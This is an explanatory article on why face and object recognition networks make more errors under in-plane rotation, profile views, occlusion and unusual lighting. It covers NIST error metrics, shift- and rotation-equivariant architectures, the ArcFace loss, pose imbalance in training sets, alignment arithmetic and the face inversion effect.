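# Why face and object recognition networks fail under rotation, profile views, occlusion and unusual lighting

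## How recognition systems work and how their errors are counted

Face recognition software tells whether two photographs show the same person, or finds one person's photograph in a large collection. Object recognition software assigns a picture to a category, such as "bus" or "teapot". Both now rely on deep neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers set by training the network on example pictures. The best networks make very few errors on clear, upright, evenly lit pictures. Many of them make more errors when the head or object turns, when something covers part of it, or when the lighting is unusual. The size of the increase depends heavily on the system and the year it was tested.

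### From photograph to decision

When a traveller opens a bank account by photographing her passport and then her own face with a phone, the software must decide whether the two faces belong to one person. Patrick Grother (2026) divides this task into steps in *Face Recognition*, a slide presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Detection finds the face in each picture. Alignment locates points such as the eyes and shifts, scales and turns the face until those points are in a standard position. A neural network converts the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers that developers also call a template or feature vector. A comparison step then gives the two embeddings a similarity score. The system reports a match if the score reaches a threshold chosen by the system's owner. A bank may choose a different threshold from a police force.

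Research systems commonly compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which treats each list of numbers as an arrow in space and measures how closely two arrows align. For embeddings a and b, it is (a · b) / (|a| |b|), the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Engineers train the network so that photographs of one person give arrows in nearly the same direction and photographs of different people give arrows far apart. If training goes well, the network also produces usable embeddings for people who were not in the training photographs.

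Commercial developers keep their networks secret and choose their own scoring scales. In *State of the Art in Biometrics*, another set of NIST slides, Grother, Ngan and Watson warn that the scores are neither probabilities nor "percentage matches". Grother's 2026 slides show how different algorithms scored two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia gave the pair 6803.72 and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave it 0.4118, and both scores were strong matches on their own scales. A 2014 algorithm from Cogent gave the pair 2521 and failed to match the photographs.

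An object classifier instead chooses from a set of labels that its designers fix before training. ImageNet, the best-known research benchmark, uses 1,000. The network computes one number for each label, and a standard formula called softmax turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to one. The share of label k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all labels j, where z_k is the network's number for label k. The classifier outputs the label with the largest share. In its plain form it has no threshold and no way to answer "none of these", so a teapot photographed from below still receives one of the 1,000 labels. Testers usually report top-1 accuracy, the fraction of pictures for which the top label is correct. Rotation therefore typically makes an object classifier choose a wrong label, whereas in face recognition it typically makes a score drop too low.

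### The vocabulary of turning

Three angles describe a head's orientation relative to the camera. Roll is tilting the head towards a shoulder, yaw is turning it left or right, and pitch is nodding it up or down. A yaw of 90 degrees gives a full profile view.

Rolling the head in front of a camera has almost the same effect as rotating the picture itself, which researchers call in-plane rotation. In-plane rotation does not hide or reveal any surfaces, so software can largely undo roll by rotating the picture back. Yaw and pitch change the viewpoint. The head turns in depth, or the camera moves around it, and some surfaces disappear while others come into view. In a profile view, the nose and near cheek hide the far cheek, which is called self-occlusion, and rotating the picture cannot bring the far cheek back. The same distinction applies to objects. Turning a photograph of a chair upside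 down does not change which surfaces it shows, but photographing the chair from underneath does.

Two further terms describe how a network's output responds to such changes. Let f be the network, x a picture and T a change, such as a rotation by 30 degrees. The network is invariant to T if f(Tx) = f(x), meaning the output stays the same. It is equivariant to T if f(Tx) = T′f(x), where T′ is a known, corresponding change of the output. A face detector should be equivariant to shifts, so that if a face moves 20 pixels to the right, the box it draws around the face does too. The embedding of a face should ideally be invariant to yaw, since the person remains the same. Complete invariance is not always desirable, because a digit reader that is invariant to a half turn cannot tell a 6 from a 9.

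### A worked example

Real embeddings hold hundreds of numbers, but the four invented ones in this example hold three each, and all have length 1. Anna's first frontal photograph gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) and her second gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). Her profile photograph gives (0.28, 0, 0.96). A frontal photograph of another woman, Bea, gives (0, 0.6, −0.8). Because every embedding has length 1, the cosine similarity of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For Anna's two frontal photographs, it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96.

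| Anna's first frontal photograph compared with | Cosine similarity | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's second frontal photograph | 0.96 | match | match |
| Anna's profile photograph | 0.22 | no match (an error) | match |
| Bea's frontal photograph | 0.36 | no match | match (an error) |

At a threshold of 0.50, the two frontal photographs of Anna match easily, but her profile fails. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 admits the profile but also admits Bea, because in this example turning to profile moves Anna's embedding further from her frontal one than Bea's is. No threshold can sort all three comparisons correctly, but a better embedding could.

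### The two errors of verification

Verification, or one-to-one comparison, checks whether two pictures show the same person, such as a traveller's face and the photo in their document. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that the system rejects. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between pictures of different people that it accepts. NIST estimates each rate by running many comparisons with known answers. For the FMR, it recommends pairing people of similar age, sex and ethnicity. Random pairs would make the test too easy, since few systems confuse, for example, a boy with an old woman.

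A higher threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, so either number means little without the other. Testers therefore settle on a tolerable FMR, find the threshold that produces it, and report the FNMR at that threshold. A common choice is an FMR of one in a million, which is also roughly what Apple claims for its phone-unlocking system Face ID. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a trade-press report of March 2026, gives a sense of ordinary performance. An algorithm from the company Iris ID came 112th among more than 350 on photographs taken at border crossings, with an FNMR of 0.0108 at that setting. It rejected about 11 in every 1,000 genuine pairs. (The "FRTE" in the headline stands for Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. As NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* page explains, the older name was Face Recognition Vendor Test,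 or FRVT, and older results carry it.)

When an algorithm was developed can matter more than anything else about it. Grother, Ngan and Watson plot the algorithms that one company, Rank One Computing (now ROC), submitted between 2017 and 2023. With the FMR held at one in a million, the FNMR fell from 28% to under 0.2%.

Some failures do not count towards either rate. A detector may miss a face, or a camera with a built-in quality check may reject a poor picture and ask for another. Grother and colleagues compare two airport cameras. One has no face detector or quality check, so it always captures a picture, but the recognition system makes more false non-matches. The other has both and rejects some attempts, which lowers the FNMR. This matters for pose and occlusion because a system that rejects every turned head can have an excellent FNMR without being able to recognise turned heads at all.

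### Searching a database

Identification, or one-to-many search, compares one photograph with a database of photographs, called a gallery. The simplest measure is rank-one accuracy, the share of searches in which the right person appears as the top candidate. The rank-one miss rate is the share in which that person does not. Neither measure depends on a threshold, and both suit police investigations, where a human reviewer checks a list of candidates.

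A system that acts without a reviewer needs a threshold, and two more rates measure its errors at that threshold. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that still return someone at or above the threshold. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the gallery that fail to return them at or above it. The same search can count as a success by rank and a miss by threshold. In a gallery that contains only Anna's first frontal photograph and Bea's, a search with Anna's profile photograph scores 0.22 for Anna and −0.77 for Bea. Anna is at rank one, but her score is below a threshold of 0.50.

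Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, searched police mugshots against a gallery of 12 million people and found thousands of cases in which the right photograph ranked first but scored too low for unattended use. With good portraits, the best algorithms had rank-one miss rates approaching 0.1%. When the testers required that at most one in 1,000 searches for people not in the gallery return anyone, the two best algorithms missed 3 to 5% of the people who were in it, and the other leading algorithms on the same chart missed more than 8%.

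The threshold has to be so high because the gallery is so large. An FMR of one in a million is strict for unlocking a phone, but a search through 12 million strangers at that rate would return about 12 wrong people on average. In the 2021 report, Grother and colleagues ran 331,201 searches for people who were not in the gallery, making almost 4 trillion comparisons. Allowing a false alarm in one search in 400 would permit 828 false alarms, or about one per 5 billion comparisons. At thresholds that strict, poor photographs and photographs taken many years apart score too low to match, while twins and lookalikes still score above the threshold.

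A claim that an algorithm is "99.5% accurate" therefore means almost nothing on its own. Grother, Ngan and Watson list questions a buyer should ask about it. If the figure is a hit rate by rank, what was the rank, and how big was the database? If it is a rate of correct acceptances, what was the rate of false ones? For the failures in this field, a buyer should also ask what the photographs looked like.

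### The capture envelope

Face recognition systems are supposed to work within a stated range of viewing conditions, which Grother calls the "capture envelope". He lists pose, illumination, expression, resolution, blur, occlusion, closed eyes, compression and distortion. He gives numbers only for pose, and the limits are narrow: 8 degrees of roll either way, 5 degrees of yaw (a turn most people would not notice) and 5 degrees of pitch.

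Limits of this kind apply to passport photographs. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO and IEC) jointly publish the standards for face images in identity documents. ISO/IEC (2005) published the first, 19794-5, in June 2005 and amended it in 2007 and 2009. ISO/IEC (2019) published its successor, 39794-5, in December 2019. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets passport specifications, relies on these standards for the portrait. They describe a canonical picture, with the head upright and facing the camera, the expression neutral, the light even and nothing covering the face. ISO/IEC (2025) has since added a standard for software that scores how well a photograph conforms.

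Algorithms can recognise a face turned well beyond the standard's 5-degree envelope, as Grother's photographs of himself show. He placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with earlier and later snapshots. Algorithms from about 2023 returned him at rank one, with a high score, from pictures at 50 and 60 degrees of yaw, from one in sunglasses and from one in shadow. A companion slide labelled 2026 adds hits at 55 degrees of pitch and at 90 degrees of yaw. Because these pictures are all of one man and are grouped by whether the search succeeded, they show that such matches are possible but can't be used to estimate how often they occur. Among the failures he shows, one picture did not return him in the first 50 candidates, and with another only one algorithm found him, at rank 15.

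ROC (2024), a developer with an interest in the result, reported that several algorithms reached about 95% rank-one accuracy when matching profile to frontal mugshots among 1.6 million people. It acknowledged that mugshots are a constrained use.

Recognition algorithms work on a wider range of photographs than the narrow one the standard allows. The standard's limits are fixed, but the range an algorithm can handle depends on the algorithm, the threshold and the size of the gallery, and it has widened over the years. Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST* reported in November 2024 that NIST wanted tests to find the extremes at which an image becomes impractical for matching, which suggests that nobody had yet measured them well.

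Outside the envelope, networks produce false matches as well as missed ones. Grother plots both error rates rising with yaw and gives an example in which a face only 32 by 24 pixels scored high against a picture of a different person. He advises keeping such anomalous pictures out of the network.

### Who took the photographs

In 2021, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of NIST reported rank-one miss rates near 0.1%, but they reject the claim that recognition of cooperative people is a solved problem. They write that the low rates come from "mostly excellent cooperative live-capture mugshot images collected with an attendant present". Accuracy declines when images are taken without a dedicated photographic set-up and without a person or program to check their quality.

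Their own test included photographs from registered-traveller kiosks, machines resembling cash dispensers whose pictures were not originally intended for automated recognition. Error rates on these were often above 20%, even with the more accurate algorithms of the time. The report attributes these errors to faces cut off at the edge of the picture and heads pitched far downward. The result shows that error rates can be much higher when no attendant supervises the photograph. Kiosk pictures differ from mugshots in several ways at once, however, so the 20% figure, which dates from March 2021, does not measure the effect of pitch alone.

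Mugshot studios remove most of the variation in pose before any algorithm runs. In an annex to its December 2019 report on demographic differences, NIST notes that the camera stands about two metres away and that subjects are usually told to look at it, so pitch should vary little. Many other cameras stay at one height whatever the person's height, and pitch is known to affect most algorithms. Studio-like pictures also dominate the test data. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), the earlier edition of the same evaluation, used 26.6 million "reasonably well-controlled" portraits as its main set and 200,000 side views as one of its smaller sets.

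According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, accuracy is much lower, and harder to measure, for surveillance pictures of people who are not cooperating. Even with studio photographs, measured accuracy depends on which pictures are included. When NIST revised its frontal mugshot results in March 2020, it removed images that did not belong in the set. Most were profile views, but some showed faces on T-shirts, in tattoos or in photographs on the wall behind the subject. Removing them lowered the miss rate of every algorithm.

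## Where a network's tolerance to change comes from

Developers have three ways to widen the range of pictures a network can handle. They can choose an architecture (the fixed arrangement of calculations inside the network) that always gives the same result despite a certain change. They can collect training pictures in which the change occurs. They can also add rotated, cropped, darkened or otherwise altered copies of the pictures they already have, which is called augmentation.

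Tolerance built into a network's architecture applies to every picture, including pictures unlike anything in the training set. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) explains that if a network f satisfies f(Tx) = f(x) for every shift T and classifies a training picture correctly, it must also classify every shifted copy correctly, so training on those copies would add nothing. However, engineers can build in tolerance to only a few simple changes this way. Training pictures and augmentation can cover any change that someone can photograph or simulate, but the resulting tolerance may not extend to other kinds of picture.

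### Convolution and shifts

Convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s, have some built-in tolerance to shifts in position. A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The weights are the same at every position, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears.

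A row of eight pixels is enough to show this. One pixel is bright (1) and the rest are dark (0). The filter (−1, 2, −1) responds to isolated bright spots, and a standard step called ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero. The table shows these steps for the original row and for the same row with the bright spot moved one pixel to the right.

| Step | Spot at position 4 | Spot at position 5 |
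|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| After the filter | 0 0 −1 2 −1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 −1 2 −1 0 0 |
| After ReLU | 0 0 0 2 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 2 0 0 0 |
| Positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 only | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 2 0 |

The right-hand column is the left-hand column moved by one position, down to the ReLU step. This is shift equivariance, and it holds for any picture and any filter, apart from effects at the picture's edges. If the network then adds up all the responses, both versions total 2, so the total is invariant to the shift.

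Most convolutional networks shrink their intermediate results, for example by keeping only every second value. This subsampling saves computing time, but in the last row it deletes the response to the first spot and keeps the response to the second, so the totals are 0 and 2. Shifting the spot by two pixels would not change the total. Each further halving doubles the smallest harmless shift, to 4 pixels, then 8, then 16. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, put the combined factor at 60 for InceptionResNetV2, a large network of the time. Exact invariance therefore holds for only one in 3,600 (60 × 60) possible shifts.

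They also measured how much this matters in practice by testing six trained networks on 1,000 random ImageNet pictures, moving or resizing each picture by one pixel, a change too small for a person to notice. When they shifted the cropping window by one pixel, two published versions of ResNet50, a widely used network, changed their top label for 6% and 14% of the pictures. When they shrank the picture, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the figures were 20% and 29%. These rates are for ordinary one-pixel shifts, not ones chosen to fool the networks.

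The textbook remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before subsampling it. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, applied this to max-pooling, a common step that takes the largest value in each small window. His example is the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. Max-pooling in windows of two gives 0 1 0 1, but after a shift by one pixel it gives 1 1 1 1. Zhang instead took the maximum of the window at every position, then blurred the result before discarding half of it. The outputs for the original and shifted rows become 0.5 1 0.5 1 and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75, which are much closer to each other.

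On ImageNet, Zhang's strongest blur raised ResNet50's consistency, which is how often two shifted copies of a picture receive the same label, from 89.20% to 91.31%. Accuracy also rose, from 76.16% to 77.04%, even though blurring removes detail. The effect was larger on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten categories. Without shifted copies in training, blurring raised consistency from 88.1% to as much as 98.1%. Training the unblurred network with shifted copies raised it to 96.6%. Consistency fell when Zhang let training adjust the blur. He attributes this to training not explicitly rewarding shift invariance.

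In a later version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's ImageNet networks and called blurring a partial solution. With small pictures on a background, a one-pixel shift still changed the top label about 15% of the time. They traced the problem to steps such as ReLU, which can make a blurred signal sharp again. In their example, blurring and subsampling turn a bright spot into 0 4 4 0 and the same spot shifted into 1 6 1 0. Both add up to 8, but if the next step discards everything below 5, the totals become 0 and 6.

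On CIFAR-10, a network without any subsampling was exactly shift-invariant and about as accurate as the ordinary version (roughly 80%), but this approach requires too much computation for large pictures. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) keeps subsampling but uses the picture's content to select which positions to retain. Its consistency tests use circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the other. A real camera movement brings new scenery into the frame, so the guarantee of shift invariance does not fully apply. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern networks still handle small, realistic changes to the image poorly.

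### Rotating the filters as well

Ordinary convolution offers no comparable protection against rotation. A filter that responds to vertical edges will respond to the sides of a door frame, but turning the photograph 90 degrees makes those sides horizontal, and the response disappears. A network can learn separate filters for vertical and horizontal edges, and many do, but the architecture does not force one to be a rotated copy of the other.

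Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, made them match by construction. In ordinary convolution, the response at position x is

(f ⋆ ψ)(x) = Σ f(y) ψ(y − x),

where f is the picture, ψ is the filter and the sum runs over all pixel positions y. Cohen and Welling replaced the shift x with a more general movement g:

(f ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σ f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y).

Here g is any combination of a shift and a rotation by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and g⁻¹ is the movement that undoes it. For a pure shift by x, g⁻¹y is y − x, which gives the ordinary formula again. Because g includes four rotations, the layer applies each filter in four orientations and produces four response maps instead of one. In later layers, the sum runs over both positions and orientations. The movements form a group, because performing one after another gives another movement in the set and each can be undone.

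If u is a quarter turn of the picture, the response at g becomes the response that was previously at u⁻¹g. The responses keep their values and only change places. Every layer preserves this property, so a network that takes the largest response over all positions and orientations at the end gives the same output for all four orientations of a picture. (Subsampling weakens the guarantee here just as it does for shifts.)

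Cohen and Welling tested group convolutions on 62,000 randomly rotated handwritten digits. An ordinary network had an error rate of 5.03%, compared with 2.28% for a network with group convolutions and about the same number of weights. A third version, which discarded the orientations after every layer instead of only at the end, had an error rate of 3.21%. Discarding orientation early loses information about how the strokes are turned relative to one another. Group convolutions also helped with upright photographs. On CIFAR-10, adding rotated and mirrored copies of the filters cut a network's error rate from 9.45% to 6.46% without data augmentation, and from 5.61% to 4.94% with it.

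The guarantee covers only quarter turns, and Cohen and Welling acknowledge that their method works only for a discrete set of movements. A 30-degree rotation moves most points to positions between the pixels of a square grid, so the network must still learn to tolerate it through training. The method suits pictures with no natural upright position. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) applies it to microscope images of tissue.

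Group convolution on photographs cannot be extended to a head turning in depth. Its proof relies on a rotated picture containing the same values as the original in different places, so that each new pixel can be looked up in the old picture. A frontal picture has no values for surfaces that appear only in profile, and two people who look alike from the front may have different profiles, so no rule can calculate the profile from the frontal picture alone. Without such a rule, there is no T to put into f(Tx) = f(x). Cohen and Welling mention groups of movements in three-dimensional space as future work, but these act on three-dimensional data such as scans.

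Another approach is to undo the rotation before the network processes the picture, as face recognition systems do in the alignment step. *RECON* (Urbano, Romero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general version that estimates an input's orientation and turns it to a standard position. The method can be attached to a trained network, and the paper reports that it improves performance without retraining. Applied to photographs, it has the same limit as group convolution.

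### What vision transformers have to learn

Many recent recognition networks are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and use the same weights to convert each patch into a list of numbers. They then repeatedly update each list with a weighted mixture of the others, an operation called attention. Attention by itself ignores the order of the patches, so designers add a code for each patch's position.

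A transformer keeps only the shared weights from convolution's built-in handling of shifts. If an object moves by exactly one patch, its patches keep their contents but receive different position codes. If it moves by one pixel, the contents of its patches change too. Nothing in the standard design handles rotation or viewpoint. A transformer must learn these tolerances from its training images, although hybrid designs such as ConViT restore some of convolution's structure.

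The evidence does not show that transformers are much more fragile than convolutional networks. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) compared 38 networks, including both types, on computer-generated pictures of rotated objects. All of them lost accuracy, and the size of the loss depended little on architecture and far more on the size of the training set. The best network was trained on 300 million pictures with strong augmentation that included rotations. It coped very well with rotated pictures, but less well with objects turned in depth.

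*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) tests which changes are easy to learn. Each network was trained on small changes to shapes from ModelNet10, a collection of three-dimensional shapes in ten categories, and then tested on larger changes. No network had much difficulty with changes of size, and shifts were the hardest. The transformer nearly matched PointNet, a network designed for three-dimensional points, on rotations and reflections, and did slightly better on shifts. These networks received the coordinates of shapes, so the order of difficulty may differ for photographs, where turning an object also hides part of it.

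### How the training objective creates tolerance

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. Developers commonly train face networks as classifiers, with each person in the training set as one category. The final layer holds one vector per person, which acts as a centre for the embeddings of that person's photographs. After training, developers discard this layer and keep the part that produces embeddings.

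Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, introduced a widely used loss of this kind. For a photograph of person y, let θ_y be the angle between its embedding and that person's centre, and let θ_j be its angle to the centre of another person j. The loss for the photograph is

L = −log [ exp(s cos(θ_y + m)) / ( exp(s cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ exp(s cos θ_j) ) ],

where the sum runs over everyone except y. This is the softmax share of the right person with one alteration. The method adds a margin m to the angle for the right person, which makes the photograph look further from its own centre than it is. Deng and colleagues set the scale s to 64 and the margin to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees.

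Suppose there are only two people, Anna and Bea, and a photograph of Anna lies 40 degrees from her centre and 60 degrees from Bea's. Without a margin, its loss is practically zero, so training would leave it where it is. With the margin, the formula uses almost 69 degrees instead of 40, and the loss rises to about 8.7. Training therefore keeps pulling the photograph towards Anna's centre until it is well over 29 degrees closer to that centre than to Bea's.

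The loss formula contains no term for pose, light or age. The network becomes tolerant of yaw only because the training set includes both frontal and turned photographs of some people, and the loss falls when the embeddings of the same person's photographs move closer together. If every training photograph were frontal, the loss could reach its minimum wherever the network placed profiles. The same applies to face masks, sunglasses and shadows. Training also does not teach the network to ignore a feature that stays the same in all of a person's photographs. If a man wears the same glasses in all his training photographs, the glasses help to identify him and the loss does not penalise the network for using them.

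*PoseFace* (2021) changes the loss to compensate for a shortage of profiles. It sets the margin for each photograph to m_b + r·δ, where m_b is the usual margin, δ is an extra amount and r grows from 0 to 1 as the face turns away from the camera. The larger margin requires turned faces to lie closer to their centres than frontal faces do. This gives more weight to the profiles already in the training set but adds no new ones.

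### The poses in the training photographs

CASIA-WebFace, a research training set collected from the web, has 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people. *Multi-Task Convolutional Neural Network for Pose-Invariant Face Recognition* (2017) estimates that 88% of the photographs show faces within 30 degrees of frontal, which leaves an average of fewer than six per person with the face turned further. The count relies on software that estimates head pose only roughly. Huber, Luu and colleagues used such software for a similar purpose in *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (2023), and it was wrong by about 8 degrees on average.

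Other sets from the web have the same imbalance. *M2FPA* (2019) reports that the well-known sets LFW, IJB-A, VGGFace2 and CelebA have many nearly frontal faces and few profiles. *UMDFaces* (2016) reports a wider spread of yaw in its own collection, so the imbalance varies between sets. Larger sets do not necessarily have more views of each person. The cleaned set in *WebFace260M* (2022) has 42 million faces in a large range of poses, but it covers 2 million people with an average of 21 photographs each, less than half the average in CASIA-WebFace. If 12% of those photographs showed faces turned by more than 30 degrees, the average person would have two or three such views.

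*Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems* (2017) shows experimentally that this imbalance causes errors, using computer-generated faces to fully control the poses in the training set. Recognition was close to perfect at every angle when yaw was spread evenly over the whole range, but it dropped sharply for extreme poses when the same number of training pictures were mostly frontal. When all the training faces were within 45 degrees of frontal, recognition also dropped beyond that range. The network was AlexNet, an early design, and generated faces are simpler than real ones, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current systems. But because only the training poses changed, the experiment isolates their effect, which comparisons of web collections cannot do.

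Generated faces could in principle fill the gap, but generators tend to copy the imbalance. Huber and colleagues found that synthetic face sets had a similar distribution of attributes, including head position, to the real photographs they were based on. *Towards Large-Scale Pose-Invariant Face Recognition Using Face Defrontalization* (2025) instead generates turned views from frontal faces. To train the generator, the researchers needed paired frontal and profile photographs of about 50,000 people, which they cannot release for privacy reasons. Adding views rotated in depth therefore still depends on real profile photographs.

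Photographers' habits shape object sets in a similar way. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes of the dogs in ImageNet's "Tibetan terrier" category and found that almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. Other categories have a usual orientation. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) reports that turning the test pictures by 90 degrees reduced a convolutional network's accuracy by 55% for vehicles and 50% for buildings, but by only 4% for invertebrates such as insects. Balls and flowers were also little affected, because they are round. Most invertebrates are not round, but their training photographs show them in many orientations, while vehicles and buildings nearly always appear upright.

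### Whether tolerance carries over

A face recognition network must apply the tolerance it learned from the people in its training set to strangers. Object classifiers have a similar problem with categories that have few training pictures. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022) points out that a change in lighting affects all categories in much the same way, so a network could in principle learn from the common categories to ignore it in the rare ones. But the paper warns that classifiers may have difficulty learning such invariances for rare categories.

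Azulay and Weiss found that their networks had learned to tolerate shifts mainly in pictures that resembled the training pictures, even though augmentation had included each training picture at many positions. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the top label for pictures with close matches in the training set, but it did so in nearly 30% of cases for unusual pictures, such as a dog seen at a distance among other objects.

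*Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that tolerance learned on some categories of object carries over to others. Learning to tolerate rotated buses, for example, also produced tolerance of rotated chairs. The networks trained on computer-generated objects under changes such as rotation, then matched objects from categories that were new to them. They chose from five possible answers, so guessing would score 20%. They scored about 90% for every change except viewpoint, where they scored about 70%. As few as 50 training objects from ten categories were enough.

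The two findings are compatible, because the 2021 experiments changed the category but kept the same clean, computer-generated style, while Azulay and Weiss tested pictures that differed from the training set in size and composition. Tolerance seems to carry over to new categories more easily than to new kinds of picture. This would help a face system, because aligned faces resemble one another far more than buses resemble chairs. However, tolerance to changes in viewpoint carried over least well in the 2021 experiments, and viewpoint is also the change that web photographs of faces cover least thoroughly.

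Tolerance carries over less well from one kind of change to another. In the 2021 experiments, networks had to train on each change specifically, except that training on either brightness or contrast helped with the other. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) found a few more links. Networks that had learned to tolerate rotation and shear (slanting the picture) also tolerated mirror images better, but the reverse was not true. Developers therefore cannot expect training on rotated pictures to prepare a network for profiles or shadows.

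The 2026 experiments on ModelNet10 varied the size of a change but included no new categories, so they do not test the 2021 result on viewpoint. Urbano and colleagues question whether tolerance should always carry over. They argue that the changes an object naturally undergoes differ from case to case and rarely match the set a designer fixes in advance. Their method therefore estimates the natural range of orientations for each input, so it can also detect an orientation outside that range.

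## Faces and objects turned or upside down in the picture

Many recognition systems fail on pictures with in-plane rotation, although this should be the easiest change to handle because turning the picture back undoes it. Some systems have no step that does this. Others can do it only after finding the face, which is harder when the face is not upright.

Every stage of a face recognition system relies on upright faces. Developers train the detector mostly on upright faces. Alignment needs the positions of the eyes and other points on the face, which come from the detector or from a program that runs after it. Developers train the embedding network on faces that alignment has already straightened, so its training data contains almost no rotated faces.

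### How alignment cancels roll

Alignment starts from a few landmarks, commonly the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It looks for the rotation, scale and shift that bring these points closest to fixed positions in a standard picture. A point at (u, v) moves to

u′ = s(u cos θ − v sin θ) + a

v′ = s(u sin θ + v cos θ) + b,

where θ is the angle of rotation, s is the scale, and a and b are the shifts across and down. Two landmarks give four equations for these four unknowns, so the fit is exact. With more landmarks, the software chooses the values that make the sum of the squared distances between the moved landmarks and their standard positions as small as possible.

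Suppose a woman tilts her head until the line between her eyes slopes at 53 degrees. Counting pixels from the top left corner, one eye is at (100, 100) and the other at (160, 180), which puts them 100 pixels apart. In the standard picture, the eyes belong at (40, 50) and (80, 50), level and 40 pixels apart. The scale is therefore 0.4. Turning the line back by 53 degrees requires cos θ = 0.6 and sin θ = −0.8, and putting the first eye in its place gives a = −16 and b = 58. The formulas become

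u′ = 0.24u + 0.32v − 16

v′ = −0.32u + 0.24v + 58.

Her mouth moves from (50, 200) in the photograph to (60, 90), midway between the eyes and 40 pixels below them, as in an upright face.

Alignment depends on accurate landmarks. If the landmark finder misplaces one eye by 10 pixels perpendicular to the line between the eyes, the face stays tilted by about 6 degrees. If it swaps the two eyes, the same calculation puts the mouth at (60, 10), which is 40 pixels above the eyes, and the embedding network receives a centred but upside-down face. If the software finds no landmarks, it cannot align the face.

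### Finding a face that is not upright

Photo collections for testing face detectors contain few rotated faces. FDDB, for example, has 5,171 faces, nearly all upright, in 2,845 news photographs. In *Real-Time Rotation-Invariant Face Detection with Progressive Calibration Networks* (2018), Shi, Shan and colleagues made three more test sets by turning every FDDB photograph left, right and upside down. When allowed 100 false alarms per test set, their detector, PCN, found 87.8% of the upright faces, 87.1% of those turned left, 87.3% of those turned right and 87.5% of those upside down.

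A detector can therefore work almost equally well at any in-plane rotation. These numbers do not measure how often an ordinary detector misses a rotated face, because every detector in the comparison had some way of handling rotation.

*MIDV-2020* (2021) tested MTCNN, an ordinary, widely used face detector that also supplies landmarks for alignment, on pictures of identity documents. On scans of rotated documents, its average precision, a summary of how many faces it finds and how many false alarms it raises, was 0.99. This dropped to 0.90 when the test required the detector's box to overlap the correct box more closely. MTCNN found nearly all the faces but placed its boxes less exactly than on the other pictures. The test was easy because portraits on documents are clear and frontal. The researchers had also used MTCNN to help draw the boxes that served as correct answers, which probably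 raised its scores.

When a detector misses a face, the system never computes an embedding for it. A border kiosk can prompt the traveller to try again, but in a search through old photographs, the person is absent from the results, and nobody sees a low score that might lead them to look again.

### What the embedding network does with an inverted face

Turning a face upside down harms people's ability to recognise it more than turning most other objects does. Psychologists call this the inversion effect. To test networks for it, researchers skip the search for a face in a larger scene and give the network prepared pictures, so that failures to find the face don't count as recognition errors.

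Tian, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared VGG-Face, a network trained to identify 2,622 people, with an AlexNet trained on the object categories of ImageNet. They retrained only the last layer of each network to recognise 30 new people and 30 individual cups, using 75 pictures of each. On other upright pictures, VGG-Face chose the right person or cup 67.8% of the time and AlexNet 69%, compared with 1.67% for guessing. The final test used 50 upright and 50 inverted pictures of every person and cup.

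AlexNet and VGG-Face both lost accuracy on inverted pictures. AlexNet's losses on faces and cups did not differ significantly, but VGG-Face lost much more accuracy on faces than on cups. VGG-Face labelled 83% of the inverted faces as cups, compared with 0.3% for AlexNet.

VGG-Face and AlexNet differ in architecture as well as training, so Tian and colleagues tested each architecture with the other kind of training. VGG-16, which has the same architecture as VGG-Face, showed no inversion effect when trained on objects, but an AlexNet trained on faces did. The effect therefore comes from learning to tell faces apart, and it can arise in either architecture.

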